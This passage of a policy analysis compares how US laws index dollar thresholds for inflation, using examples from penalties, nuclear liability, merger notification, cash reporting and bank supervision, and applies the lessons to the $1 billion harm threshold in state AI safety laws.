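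In March 2003, GAO asked Congress to fix these problems, and Congress did so in November 2015. The 2015 act ordered a single "catch-up" increase and then yearly adjustments, rounded to the nearest dollar. The maximum fine for a willful workplace-safety violation had been $70,000 since 1990 and rose 78 percent to $124,709, according to the Department of Labor's *Inflation Adjustment Act Interim Final Rules* (2016).

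The catch-up had its own limit: no penalty could rise by more than 150 percent. The fine for employers who fail to report that they have stopped paying an injured dockworker had risen only $10 since 1927, from $100 to $110. The catch-up raised it to $275, but fully adjusting the original $100 for inflation would have raised it to about $1,370.

Congress had a financial reason to act as well as a legal one. The Congressional Budget Office expected the change to raise $1.3 billion over ten years, according to WilmerHale's *Civil Fines Jump Across Agencies Under Inflation Adjustment Act* (2016).

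The new formula worked much better than the old one. GAO's *Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) found that all 49 agencies subject to the act adjusted their penalties in 2024. Some agencies have been slow to publish their adjustments. The Department of Health and Human Services published its 2023 amounts in October of that year and its 2025 amounts only in January 2026, according to Verisk (2026), a data company that advises insurers.

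### The cancelled adjustment of 2026

The 2015 act bases each year's adjustment on the CPI for the previous October. The 2026 adjustment therefore required the October 2025 figure, which is missing because of the government shutdown. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cancelled that month's report on November 21 because it could not recover some of the data after the shutdown, according to Bloomberg Government's *BLS Axes October CPI Report, Sets Dec. 18 for November Data* (2025).

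Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, cancelled the 2026 adjustment the following April. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, Vought (2026) reasoned that the act requires October data and provides no alternative, so agencies have no authority to use another month's. He added that companies could challenge penalties calculated any other way. Agencies therefore kept their 2025 amounts, including a maximum of $165,514 for a willful workplace-safety violation.

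The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which uses the CPI to calculate the rebates that drug companies owe Medicare, also needed the missing figure for October 2025. It used November's instead, because its statute refers to a quarter and November was the first month of that quarter with data. The two agencies reached opposite results mainly because the other agency's statute specifies October.

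The cancellation had little effect in its first year. Consumer prices were rising at about 3 percent a year in the autumn of 2025, so the maximum workplace-safety fine would have gone up by roughly $5,000. But the shortfall may last, because the act measures inflation from one October to the next, and the 2027 adjustment also requires the missing figure for October 2025. If the White House reads the act the same way again, there will be no adjustment in 2027 either, and one in 2028 would cover only the year from October 2026. Penalties would then not reflect the 6.9 percent rise in prices between October 2024 and October 2026 until Congress passed another law.

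A different formula would have avoided this. The Coast Guard limits what shipowners must pay after an oil spill. Under a federal regulation, those limits rise at least every three years by the cumulative change in the yearly average CPI since the last adjustment, so a late adjustment includes all the inflation since the previous one, as DOT's updates of the VSL do. The regulation also rounds to the nearest $100, like SB 1047's clause.

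### Payments after a nuclear accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets out who pays for a nuclear accident in the United States. After a serious accident, every reactor operator must contribute to a common fund, up to a maximum per reactor. In 2005 Congress set that maximum at $95.8 million and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to adjust it for CPI inflation at least once every five years.

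The fourth adjustment, set out in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023), raised it from $131.056 million to $158.026 million. The notice gives the rise in prices as 24.44 percent, but the new amount is only 20.6 percent higher than the old one. The two match if the rise is measured from the May 2018 index, which the commission had used for the previous adjustment, so the dollar figure seems to be right and the explanation wrong.

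The same amendment covers the amount for which the Department of Energy indemnifies its contractors if they cause a nuclear accident. That amount started at $10 billion, and the department's *Adjustment of Indemnification Amount for Inflation* (2023) raised it to $16.592 billion.

An amount adjusted every five years falls further behind rising prices until the next adjustment. By October 2026, prices were about 11 percent above the level used in 2023, so the operators' maximum would have been about $176 million if the NRC had adjusted it that month. The gap matters little for a large sum that nobody has yet had to pay in full. A five-year interval would be a bigger problem if inflation were as high as in the 1970s.

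Price-Anderson also ties one figure to the insurance market. Each operator of a large reactor must buy as much private liability insurance as insurers will sell, and the NRC recently raised the requirement from $450 million to $500 million, according to its *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance*. A rule like this works without a price index as long as a market can put a limit on the risk.

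### Merger thresholds that follow output

Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait before completing it. Congress created this duty in 1976 for deals of $15 million or more. The threshold stayed the same for 24 years while prices tripled, so companies had to report ever smaller deals in real terms. The agencies received nearly 5,000 notifications in fiscal year 2000.

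In December 2000, Congress raised the minimum to $50 million, close to the roughly $45 million that adjusting the original figure for consumer prices would have given. Companies wanted fewer filings, and the agencies wanted to concentrate on large deals. Two years later, notifications had fallen to about 1,200, though part of the drop came from the end of a merger boom.

The same amendment tied the new threshold to gross national product, the value of what a country's residents produce, which moves almost exactly like nominal GDP. The adjustments started with fiscal year 2005 and measure growth from 2003. The threshold is now $133.9 million, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026). If it had been tied to consumer prices over the same years, it would be about $87 million. After two decades of ordinary growth,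 the actual threshold is more than 50 percent higher than one tied to prices would be.

The Federal Trade Commission also lists a $1 billion limit elsewhere in the merger rules, which indexing has raised to $2.678 billion. If the AI laws' harm threshold had existed since 2003 with the same indexing clause, an attack causing $2.5 billion of damage and no casualties would no longer qualify.

Output makes sense as an index here because the threshold is meant to pick out deals that are large relative to the economy. A statute can use two indexes if its figures have different purposes. Since 2023, the deal sizes that determine a company's filing fee under the same law have followed gross national product, while the fees themselves have followed the CPI. In three years, the top of the lowest fee band rose by 17 percent, from $161.5 million to $189.6 million, and the highest fee rose by 9 percent,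 from $2.25 million to $2.46 million.

A threshold tied to output can also fall. Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) says the merger thresholds rise in most years, except during recessions. The FTC published the 2026 adjustment in January despite the shutdown, three months before Vought cancelled the penalty adjustment.

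### The $10,000 cash report

Banks, casinos and money-transfer companies must report to the Treasury when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one day. Congress required such reports in the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 but left the amount to the Treasury, which chose $10,000 in 1972 and has never changed it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, traces the figure to a 1945 executive order.

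According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the reporting threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had been adjusted for inflation. That is about $81,000 at October 2026 prices, or nearly $190,000 if the adjustment starts from 1945.

The number of reports rose by about 62 percent between fiscal years 2002 and 2023, and financial institutions filed roughly 167 million of them in the last ten of those years. GAO calls inflation only a possible contributor to the increase because the economy also grew. GAO also estimates that if the threshold had been fully indexed to inflation, institutions would have filed at least 90 percent fewer reports in every year since 2014.

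Between 2014 and 2023, law enforcement agencies used the Treasury's search system to open about 5.4 percent of the reports filed. Unread reports still burden banks, which must verify the customer's identity for each one and work out whether several smaller transactions add up to more than $10,000.

Banks and credit unions have asked for a higher threshold for reporting cash transactions. America's Credit Unions' *Updated CTR/SAR thresholds would be ‘targeted, commonsense regulatory reform’* requests at least $30,000, indexed afterwards, and notes that the Treasury secretary already has broad discretion to make the change. An AI law could give an agency the same power over the law's $1 billion threshold, but the agency might not use it. Treasury has had this power over the cash-reporting threshold for more than fifty years and has not raised it.

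In a law enacted on January 1, 2021, Congress required the Treasury to review the threshold and report by January 2022. The Cato Institute complains that the promised reports have not appeared. It also notes that the Treasury bureau in charge adjusts its penalties for inflation but not its reporting thresholds. The fine for a bank that fails to file has therefore kept up with prices, while the rule has come to cover transactions much smaller in real terms than those it first covered.

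Two recent bills would raise the reporting threshold to $30,000. One, from March 2025, was in committee in January 2026 (BillTrack50, 2025). The other, S. 3017, was introduced in October 2025 and would also adjust the threshold for inflation every five years (U.S. Senate, 2025). Neither would restore the threshold's 1972 value, since $30,000 now buys what about $3,700 bought then. Indexing from $30,000 would make the remaining loss of value permanent. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel that the administration was moving to relax the reporting requirements (Hill, 2026, *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*).

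Investigators object to a higher threshold. According to the IRS, nearly 67 percent of the investigations its criminal unit conducted in fiscal year 2025 had a main subject who appeared in cash reports. That share is much higher than GAO's figures would suggest, because the unit can use only a few of the millions of reports and still find them in most of its cases. But the statistic does not show how many of those reports concerned amounts between $10,000 and $30,000, the only ones a higher threshold would remove. The unit started 11.7 percent of its investigations from a Bank Secrecy Act filing of any kind. About nine in ten of those came from reports of suspicious activity, which banks would still have to file (IRS, 2026).

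### Two fixed lines for a catastrophe

Price-Anderson contains the closest parallel to the AI laws' definition. If the NRC finds that an accident was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the companies involved give up certain legal defenses, which makes it easier for victims to recover their losses. The accident must have released a substantial amount of radiation and done substantial damage outside the site. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criterion II* (1968), the damage is substantial if five or more people die or are hospitalized within 30 days, or if total losses reach $5 million. Lower dollar thresholds apply to losses concentrated on one person or spread over at least fifty.

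The main test sets one threshold at $5 million and another at five people killed or hospitalized, which implies a ratio of $1 million per person. The NRC's predecessor adopted the test in 1968, and nobody has changed it since. Prices are now about 9.6 times as high, so the dollar threshold would have to be about $48 million to have its original value, while inflation doesn't affect the threshold of five people.

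The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once considered changing the test. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, two public-interest groups asked it to declare the accident an extraordinary nuclear occurrence and to loosen the criteria. It refused the first request in 1980. It answered the second in October 2000, more than 21 years after the petition, when prices had more than doubled. The NRC explained in *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000) that it had given the matter low priority.

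The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the $5 million threshold would normally be met before the casualty threshold, and that it would very rarely need the casualty threshold alone. It cited Three Mile Island, which led to more than $70 million in payments, mostly for evacuation costs, with no reported deaths or injuries. The Commission did not mention inflation, which made no difference in this case because a threshold indexed since 1968 would have been about $10 million in 1979, still far below the eventual losses. An accident can pass the dollar threshold first because evacuating a town is expensive even if everyone stays healthy. The AI laws count only damage to or loss of property, so their dollar thresholds would not necessarily be met first.

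Ten of the 27 commenters took a position on changing the criteria. Eight, mainly representing electricity companies, wanted to keep them, and two state agencies wanted to change them. One utility official had warned earlier that a lower threshold would raise insurance premiums. None of the three options the NRC proposed in 1985 would have indexed the $5 million. Two would have removed it and instead counted effects such as the number of people evacuated or put out of work, which inflation does not affect. The NRC had proposed this because it thought dollar losses were too hard to estimate quickly. By 2000 it had decided that experts could estimate them well enough, and it kept the old figures.

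Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the federal government pays part of insurers' losses from a terrorist attack only if the Treasury secretary certifies the attack. The secretary cannot certify an attack that causes $5 million or less in insured property and casualty losses. This threshold is fixed. Had it kept pace with inflation, it would be about $9.3 million at October 2026 prices. The act has no separate threshold for deaths or injuries.

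Congress extended the program in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019 and kept the $5 million each time. It did change the figures that determine how much the government pays. In 2005 it added a minimum for total insured losses, below which the government pays nothing, and it raised it in steps to $200 million by 2020. It also tied the share of losses that the insurance industry must bear to insurers' deductibles, which grow with their premiums.

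The higher minimum explains why nobody has fought over the $5 million threshold. An attack that causes $7 million of insured losses may now qualify for certification even though the same damage would once have fallen below the threshold, but the government would still pay nothing unless certified losses that year passed $200 million. The Treasury certified no attacks in the program's first twenty years. Insurers have no reason to ask for a higher certification threshold, and taxpayers would save almost nothing from one.

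### Bank-size thresholds

In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In May 2018, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion. Consumer prices had risen by about 15 percent since 2010. The threshold would have been about $58 billion if it had risen with prices, and less than $70 billion if it had grown with the whole economy.

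The increase was therefore a change of policy, and its supporters mostly defended it as one. Regional banks argued that they did not threaten the financial system and that the rules cost them too much. Barney Frank, a namesake of the 2010 act, agreed that $50 billion had been too low. The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to make a large bank slightly more likely to fail.

Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had lobbied for a higher threshold, failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. In a review that April, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, concluded that how the Fed loosened its rules after the 2018 act had made supervision less effective. He also blamed the bank's managers and the Fed's own supervisors, so it is uncertain whether the old threshold would have saved the bank. But because that threshold was not indexed, the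 industry had a reason to reopen the law, and the resulting increase was much larger than indexing would have produced.

In November 2025, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, instead indexed thresholds in its own regulations to a consumer price index, normally with an adjustment every two years. The FDIC reasoned that inflation alone should not move a bank into a stricter category when neither the bank's real size nor its risk has changed. The agency could do this without Congress because it had set the figures itself.

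The FDIC raised the figures before indexing them. Since 1993, it had required a yearly independent audit for banks with at least $500 million in assets. It raised that threshold to $1 billion, slightly less than the $1.1 billion or so that inflation alone would have given. The threshold at which banks must have an auditor check their internal financial controls went from $1 billion to $5 billion, although inflation since the FDIC set it in 2005 would have justified only about $1.6 billion. The general argument for indexing supports the first increase but not most of the second, which has to be justified by the cost of these checks and how much they contribute to safety.

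### How long the figures stood still

| Figure | When first set | Now | First figure at October 2026 prices | Longest time unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, willful workplace-safety violation | $70,000 (1990) | $165,514 | $177,000 | 26 years |
| Reactor operators' maximum contribution | $95.8 million (2005) | $158.0 million | $176 million | 5 years |
| Merger notification | $15 million (1976) | $133.9 million | $88 million | 24 years |
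| Cash report | $10,000 (1972) | $10,000 | $81,000 | 54 years so far |
| Nuclear accident, damage line | $5 million (1968) | $5 million | $48 million | 58 years so far |
| Terrorism certification | $5 million (2002) | $5 million | $9.3 million | 24 years so far |
| Stricter bank supervision | $50 billion (2010) | $250 billion | $77 billion | 8 years |
| FDIC yearly audit | $500 million (1993) | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | 32 years |

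(The 1990 fine and the operators' contribution are the amounts from which the present indexing started. The calculation for the contribution runs from 2003, the base year in the statute.)

In 1975, Congress passed a law requiring mortgage lenders to disclose their lending, with an exemption for small lenders. In 1996, after prices had nearly tripled, it added a CPI clause with a one-time correction for the 21 years in between, as the U.S. Code's *Effective date* provision shows.

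Five of these unindexed figures, including that one, eventually changed, after 8, 21, 24, 26 and 32 years, a median of 24. If the AI laws' $1 billion threshold went unchanged for 24 years at 2.5 percent inflation, it would be worth about $553 million in today's dollars.

Lawmakers and regulators often revisited their rules without updating the figures. Congress renewed the terrorism program four times without changing the certification threshold. The Treasury rewrote its cash-report rules in 1987 to make banks add up related transactions, but kept the $10,000 threshold. The NRC spent years reconsidering its nuclear criteria and then kept every number. New York's treatment of its $1 billion figure in 2026 looks fairly ordinary by comparison.

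Whether drift costs somebody enough to complain seems to matter more. Companies wanted relief from merger filings, and banks wanted it from supervision, audits and cash reports. The fines are an exception because the companies that pay them gain from drift. Updating them took pressure from Congress's own auditors and the promise of revenue. Neither catastrophe line has attracted a campaign for indexing. Both apply so rarely that even a large loss in their real value costs almost nobody anything in an ordinary year. Drift in the AI harm threshold may be more noticeable, since large developers must assess the risk of a catastrophe even if none occurs, but an extra risk assessment costs much less than millions of cash reports.

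The 24-year median is an unreliable forecast because these cases are not a random sample. Auditors and lobbyists write about badly outdated amounts, so those are easier to find than amounts a legislature corrected after, for example, six years. This makes legislatures look slower than they are. Leaving out the three amounts that still haven't changed has the opposite effect. The cases are also all federal, while the AI thresholds are in state laws, and state legislatures may find it easier or harder than Congress to pass a small correction.

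## Should the ratio be updated by formula or by legislation?

A formula tied to consumer prices would keep the $1 billion threshold from shrinking in real terms, and the record of other laws suggests it would do so more reliably than legislatures. But choosing the dollar figure to pair with fifty casualties requires a judgment about what matters, which a formula cannot supply, and no AI law explains the judgment behind its present figures. Legislators could therefore leave price adjustments to a formula and set the ratio by vote. It is harder to decide what should happen to the figures in years without a vote.

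### What an indexing clause has to specify

A clause that refers only to "the CPI" is ambiguous, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes thousands of consumer price indexes every month. In *Writing an escalation contract using the Consumer Price Index*, bureau economists Crawford and Stewart (2012) advise people who tie a payment to an index to specify the population, area and range of goods it covers. They also recommend stating the starting amount, the month whose index applies, and what happens if prices fall or rise sharply. Their advice is for private contracts such as leases, but a legislature faces nearly the same choices.

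SB 1047's clause, in AGORA's copy, specifies the index, the interval and the rounding. The amounts "shall be adjusted annually", but the clause doesn't name an official to calculate and announce them. The adjustment also used prices up to December 31, and the bureau publishes December prices about two weeks into January, so for part of every January nobody could have known the current threshold.

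Rounding can keep an indexed threshold from ever rising if each adjustment starts from the last rounded figure. Suppose a $1 billion threshold is adjusted every year and rounded to the nearest $50 million, and prices rise by 2 percent a year. The first adjustment gives $1.02 billion, which rounds back to $1 billion, and so does every later one. If the agency instead calculates each adjustment from the original $1 billion and the original price level, the threshold rises to $1.05 billion in the second year.

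The clause should also refer to the percentage change in the index rather than the change in index points. In a Bureau of Labor Statistics example, the index rises from 229.815 to 232.945, which is 3.13 points but only 1.4 percent.

Federal penalties were not adjusted for inflation in 2026 because the October 2025 index was missing, so drafters now have little excuse for leaving out a fallback. *CPI or PPI Workbook* (Conforti 2019), a guide to price-adjustment clauses, suggests naming a substitute in case the data are missing or the series ends. SB 1047 would have kept its computing thresholds at their old level until the state agency adopted new ones, but it had no fallback for its price index. Keeping the old figure is reasonable for computing power, but keeping an old dollar figure lets inflation erode its real value, which the adjustment clause is meant to prevent.

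Floors and ceilings on the annual adjustment are less useful here than in a lease, where a floor protects the landlord when prices fall and a ceiling protects the tenant when they rise quickly. The harm threshold isn't a payment, so neither protection is needed, and a ceiling can do damage if inflation stays high. With a ceiling of 5 percent a year, ten years of 9 percent inflation would raise a $1 billion threshold to $1.63 billion, when it would need to reach $2.37 billion to keep its value, unless the clause carried the shortfall forward.

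The interval between adjustments probably matters least. At 2.5 percent inflation, a $1 billion threshold adjusted every five years would fall to about $884 million in real terms just before each adjustment. That $116 million shortfall is well within the error of any damage forecast. Yearly adjustment would be more exact, but developers would have to recheck their risk assessments each time the threshold moved by about $25 million.

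A clause in SB 53, for example, could require the state's Department of Finance to update the $1 billion threshold every November. The department would multiply $1 billion by that year's September figure for the national CPI for all urban consumers, not seasonally adjusted, and divide by 324.800, the figure for September 2025, when the act became law. If there were no September figure, it would use the most recent earlier one. It would round the result to the nearest $10 million and publish it, and the new threshold would apply to incidents and assessments from January 1. If the index were 3.7 percent above its September 2025 level, the new threshold would be $1.04 billion.

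The base year is partly a political choice. If California enacted such a clause in 2035, it could measure inflation from 2025, which at 2.5 percent a year would immediately raise the threshold to $1.28 billion. Or it could measure from 2035 and not restore the real value the threshold had lost by then.

### Three indexes over ten years

The table applies three indexes to the $1 billion threshold for ten years. Consumer prices rise by 2.5 percent a year throughout. Real GDP grows by 2 percent a year in the slow-growth case and 10 percent in the fast-growth case. The VSL-type index follows DOT's and HHS's earnings-based formula, with an elasticity of 1.0. Because AI could raise output without raising wages, the table shows the VSL-type index twice, once with real pay growing by 1 percent a year and once with pay growing as fast as GDP.

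| Rule | Threshold, slow growth | Share of GDP kept | Threshold, fast growth | Share of GDP kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | $1.00 billion | 64% | $1.00 billion | 30% |
| CPI | $1.28 billion | 82% | $1.28 billion | 39% |
| VSL-type, real pay up 1% a year | $1.41 billion | 91% | $1.41 billion | 43% |
| VSL-type, pay rises with GDP | $1.56 billion | 100% | $3.32 billion | 100% |
| Nominal GDP | $1.56 billion | 100% | $3.32 billion | 100% |

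The CPI row is the same in both cases, which is both the main attraction of a price index and its main weakness. If property prices follow consumer prices, whether an attack that destroys the same buildings and machines meets the threshold won't depend on the year or on how fast the economy grows. But after ten years of fast growth, the threshold would be only 39 percent as large relative to the economy as it was at the start.

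Indexing to GDP avoids that but creates a different problem. Suppose an attack hurts nobody but destroys a data center that would cost $2 billion to replace today, twice the current threshold. After ten years of fast growth, replacing the same data center would cost $2.56 billion, well below the new threshold of $3.32 billion. GDP would be the wrong index for a state that still wanted such a loss reported.

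GDP is also awkward to write into a statute because government statisticians revise it. Crawford and Stewart advise against using the "chained" version of the CPI in contracts for the same reason. A legislature would have to specify which GDP release counts and whether a later revision reopens the adjustment.

Of the three, only a VSL-type index preserves the ratio as a comparison between property and lives. At DOT's 2025 value of $14.2 million, $1 billion equals about 70 statistical lives. After ten years of slow growth, with real pay rising 1 percent a year, an unchanged $1 billion would equal about 50 and a CPI-indexed threshold about 64, while a threshold that followed the VSL would still equal 70. If legislators meant to weigh property against lives roughly as federal agencies do, they should prefer a VSL-type index.

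A formula is difficult to set because economists disagree about how fast the VSL rises with income. With pay growing by 10 percent a year, an elasticity of 0.6 would put the threshold at $2.27 billion after ten years, while an elasticity of 1.5 would put it at $5.35 billion. A legislature could avoid some of the trouble by writing the earnings series and the elasticity into the statute instead of adopting whatever value DOT publishes. If a state had tied a $1 billion threshold to DOT's figure before the 2008 revision, the threshold would have jumped to $1.93 billion when DOT changed the evidence it relied on.

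### The case for a formula

Political scientists use the term "policy drift" for when a law's effects change but its text does not. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argued that American social programs covered a shrinking share of the risks people face, although Congress had rewritten few of the programs. He thought much of this was deliberate. Opponents of a popular program rarely have the votes to cut it, but they can block the amendments that would keep it up to date.

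Hacker was writing about health care and pensions, but applied to the AI laws, his argument implies that a legislature that never discusses the $1 billion threshold is still changing the law, and a formula would stop that. He also cautioned against assuming that programs should adjust naturally to new conditions, and he accepted that some drift is inadvertent. So far, there is no sign that anyone is blocking an update to the AI threshold. *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023) adds that it is easier to suspect intent when lawmakers write a fixed sum, because anyone can foresee some inflation. That is fair, although the drafters may not have wanted that effect or even thought about it.

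Drift can make a law defeat its own purpose. *Litigating Policy Drift* gives the example of the $10 limit Congress set in 1864 on lawyers' fees in veterans' benefit claims, to protect veterans from greedy lawyers. Once inflation had removed more than 95 percent of its value, the limit in effect denied veterans a lawyer. The AI threshold carries much less risk. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion would take about 78 years to fall to $100 million in today's money, and even then the worst result would be reports about incidents that hardly anyone would call catastrophic.

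Kamin (2017), in *Legislating for Good Times and Bad*, argues that Congress responds badly to new information because it tends to change policy in large steps and then leave it alone. In 1983 it agreed on a Social Security deal meant to last at least 75 years. By 2016 the program's trustees expected the fund to run out in 2034, and Congress had done very little about it. Kamin prefers adjustments that Congress designs in advance, because they respond quickly and people can predict them.

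His definition of drift, however, includes a failure to update only if it runs against the interests of most people in the country. Nobody has asked most people whether they want the AI threshold to keep its real value, and many of them might be glad to see that value fall.

Predictability is a weaker argument for a formula here than in Social Security. A developer can predict a fixed $1 billion threshold, but not when or by how much a legislature will raise it after years without adjustment, as happened in 2018 to the benefit of regional banks. Under a price index, a developer would know roughly which attacks will count ten years from now. Since it can only estimate an attack's damage roughly anyway, either arrangement would be workable.

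The US Supreme Court has given some weight to the idea that a legislature should not have to act just to stop inflation from eroding a dollar figure. In *Randall v. Sorrell* (2006), the lead opinion gave five reasons for rejecting Vermont's limits on campaign contributions, including the state's failure to index them. A $200 limit had lost about a fifth of its value since 1997, and only incumbent legislators, who "may not diligently police" the limits, could stop the decline. The Supreme Court (2019) repeated the point about a $500 limit in Alaska that had not changed for 23 years.

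These cases offer only an analogy. Very low contribution limits create a free-speech problem, and they can protect the incumbents who would have to raise them. Legislators have no such personal stake in the AI threshold, and neither case requires a state to index a definition of harm.

The most persuasive argument for a formula is that a legislature that wants a lower limit has to pass a bill, instead of letting inflation quietly lower it. The Institute for Free Speech's *Inflation Report 2023* (2023) makes this argument about contribution limits, which the group wants raised for its own reasons. The argument applies equally to the AI threshold, and it does not depend on the formula being neutral. Legislators could still lower an indexed threshold to $800 million, but they would have to vote for it and presumably give a reason.

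### The case for a vote

An index can preserve a policy decision only if lawmakers made one. *The More It Changes, the More It Stays the Same*, a chapter on indexing in tax and Social Security law, argues that indexing may keep a policy the same "by some metric", and that it often makes sense for policymakers who want their long-term preferences to stay in force. For the AI laws, nobody knows what those preferences were. If the drafters thought of $1 billion as an amount of destruction, a price index preserves it. If they thought of $20 million as the weight of one casualty, they should prefer a VSL-type index. If they just picked a round number, there is nothing to preserve except the number itself.

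Choosing an index therefore involves the same kind of value judgment as choosing a ratio, but the judgment is made once, for all later years, and less visibly. *Litigating Policy Drift* goes further and claims there is no neutral standard for modifying a policy, since one side will call a rigid threshold stable and the other outdated.

Even the CPI depends on judgments of this sort. In *The Hidden Politics of 'Affordability'*, Grewal, Reddy and Shah (2026) argue that anyone who builds a price index must first answer "the cost of what exactly?" Early versions of the CPI were supposed to track the cost of what a working family needed to live in "decency and health". Economists later redefined the aim as tracking the cost of keeping a consumer equally satisfied, allowing for people switching to other goods when prices change. For a property damage threshold, the relevant cost is that of replacing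 what an attack destroys, which neither definition measures.

If a threshold is indexed to the CPI, a change in how the CPI is calculated can alter a state's AI law without anyone intending it. If statisticians revised the CPI so that it showed inflation of 2 percent a year instead of 3 percent, an indexed threshold would reach $1.81 billion after thirty years instead of $2.43 billion, even though property cost the same. Grewal and colleagues also describe open political pressure on the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose head President Trump dismissed in 2025 after a weak jobs report. Anyone who distorted the CPI is unlikely to do so because of an AI threshold, but the distortion would still change the threshold in any state that uses the index.

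Legislators may object to updating a figure by formula because they benefit when inflation erodes it. In 1983, leaders of both parties in Congress called for the repeal of a law indexing income tax brackets to inflation. The Republican Senate leader, Howard Baker, complained that the law put tax policy "on automatic pilot", according to Reason (1983). The magazine, which supported indexing, suspected that the critics wanted the extra revenue that inflation brought in by pushing people into higher brackets, though this may not have been true of Baker.

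Weaver (1988), in *Automatic Government*, also found it odd that Congress had indexed programs making up more than a third of the federal budget, since members gave up the chance to vote for popular benefit increases. Raising the AI threshold would please almost nobody except developers, so a state legislator would give up very little by indexing it. Legislators would also gain little by voting to raise it, so regular votes are unlikely unless something forces them.

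Because the ratio is a value judgment, elected officials should decide it, but it doesn't follow that they should leave the dollar figure alone between decisions. Keeping it at $1 billion makes property damage count for more relative to casualties at whatever rate prices rise, a rule hardly anyone would choose if a legislature put it to a vote.

### Delegation and three state indexes

State constitutional law limits how much of this work a legislature can delegate. A clause like SB 1047's should raise little difficulty, because the legislature picks the formula and an agency at most calculates the result. A power to raise the threshold "as appropriate" would be riskier, especially in New York after *Boreali*, because the agency would be deciding how much property damage matters. Adopting DOT's published VSL falls in between. The state would be following DOT's later decisions about studies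 and elasticities, and a court might object that the legislature had delegated its own choice.

Officials have found formulas legally convenient before. After President Nixon imposed wage and price controls in 1971, labor unions sued the federal agency that managed the controls. Grewal and colleagues argue that the court decisions that followed made a price index useful to agencies because it looked objective when they had to justify their discretion in court. If they are right, a formula makes delegation legally safer partly because it makes the judgment behind the formula harder to see.

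Separate indexes would also make the three states' matching thresholds diverge. California has its own statewide price index, but Illinois would probably have to choose among the bureau's regional, Chicago and national indexes. If California's index rose by 3 percent a year and the one Illinois chose rose by 2.5 percent, the two thresholds would be $64 million apart after ten years and about $330 million apart after thirty. A developer operating in both states would have to go by the lower threshold, so it would not benefit from California's higher one.

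The national index would avoid this. Crawford and Stewart point out that it also has a smaller sampling error than local indexes and that the bureau publishes it every month. The states would also need to use the same base month and rounding rule. If California measured inflation from September 2025 and Illinois from July 2026, the months they enacted their laws, their thresholds would always differ by the inflation between those dates.

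Each legislature could make its clause take effect only when the other two had enacted the same one. That would keep the figures the same in all three states, but it would let any one state delay the change for the others. A federal definition would be simpler. *California SB 53* (2025) already directs the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with federal definitions where that fits the act's purposes. This applies only to the three definitions under review, which do not include catastrophic risk.

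### Leaving the threshold alone

Someone who wants strong AI regulation could reasonably oppose any update, though no prominent participant in the debate over the three laws seems to have done so. As the threshold falls in real terms, developers have to consider more kinds of attack and report more of the damage that occurs. These duties are mostly assessment and disclosure, which cost little compared with a billion-dollar loss. The drafters also had almost no experience of AI disasters, so they may well have set the threshold too high.

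Research on policy drift has mostly concerned programs that shrink, but *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2019) also examines two that expanded, welfare and federal disability insurance. Galvin and Hacker expect people who lose from drift to organize against it. For the AI threshold, the losers would be large developers, who could afford to campaign for indexing but would probably lose too little to bother.

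Unplanned widening brings in lesser incidents without anyone asking whether the extra reports are worth having, but it is unlikely to cause as much trouble under the AI laws as it did under state sales tax laws. After a Supreme Court decision in 2018, states began to require out-of-state sellers to collect sales tax, typically once they had $100,000 of sales or more than 200 transactions in the state. According to *Litigating Policy Drift*, online trade then grew so much that the limits became a burden on small businesses, and South Dakota repealed its transaction limit in 2023. Under the AI laws, a lower harm threshold adds incidents, which are rare, and only companies that have trained frontier models must report them.

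A better objection is that inflation widens the definition for property damage but not for casualties. A legislator who wants the laws to protect more people should propose lowering the casualty threshold to 25. The speed of the widening also has nothing to do with AI. The real value of the property damage threshold would fall fastest in a decade of high inflation, even if AI systems became safer during that decade.

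SB 53's findings suggest widening the law through further legislation. They state that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". This passage is about which companies the law should cover, but it would be odd if the same legislature wanted to pass new bills to cover more companies while letting inflation expand the range of harms covered.

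### Combining a formula with a vote

Kamin treats formulas as one tool among several. Congress can also write "alarm bells" into a law, such as an expiry date that forces a decision, or adopt fast-track rules that make later amendments easier to pass. He thinks discretion is necessary when new information does not fit a formula, such as new research on how strongly carbon emissions warm the climate. Similarly, a price index can adjust the AI threshold for inflation, but legislators would have to amend the threshold if they had misjudged how bad a cyberattack would be, because no statistic would show that error.

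One combination would index the threshold to the CPI and schedule a vote on the ratio every ten years. A later legislature could ignore the schedule, since it can repeal or change what an earlier one enacted. But if it skipped a vote, the CPI adjustments would continue and the threshold would keep its purchasing power, whereas under a plan that relies on votes alone, inflation would erode it.

Legislators should vote on both thresholds, because a ratio does not determine either of them. After ten years of 2.5 percent inflation, a ratio of $20 million per casualty would have to rise to $25.6 million to keep its real value. A legislature could do this by setting the thresholds at $1.28 billion and 50 people, or at $1 billion and 39 people. The second law would be considerably stricter, even though the ratio was the same.

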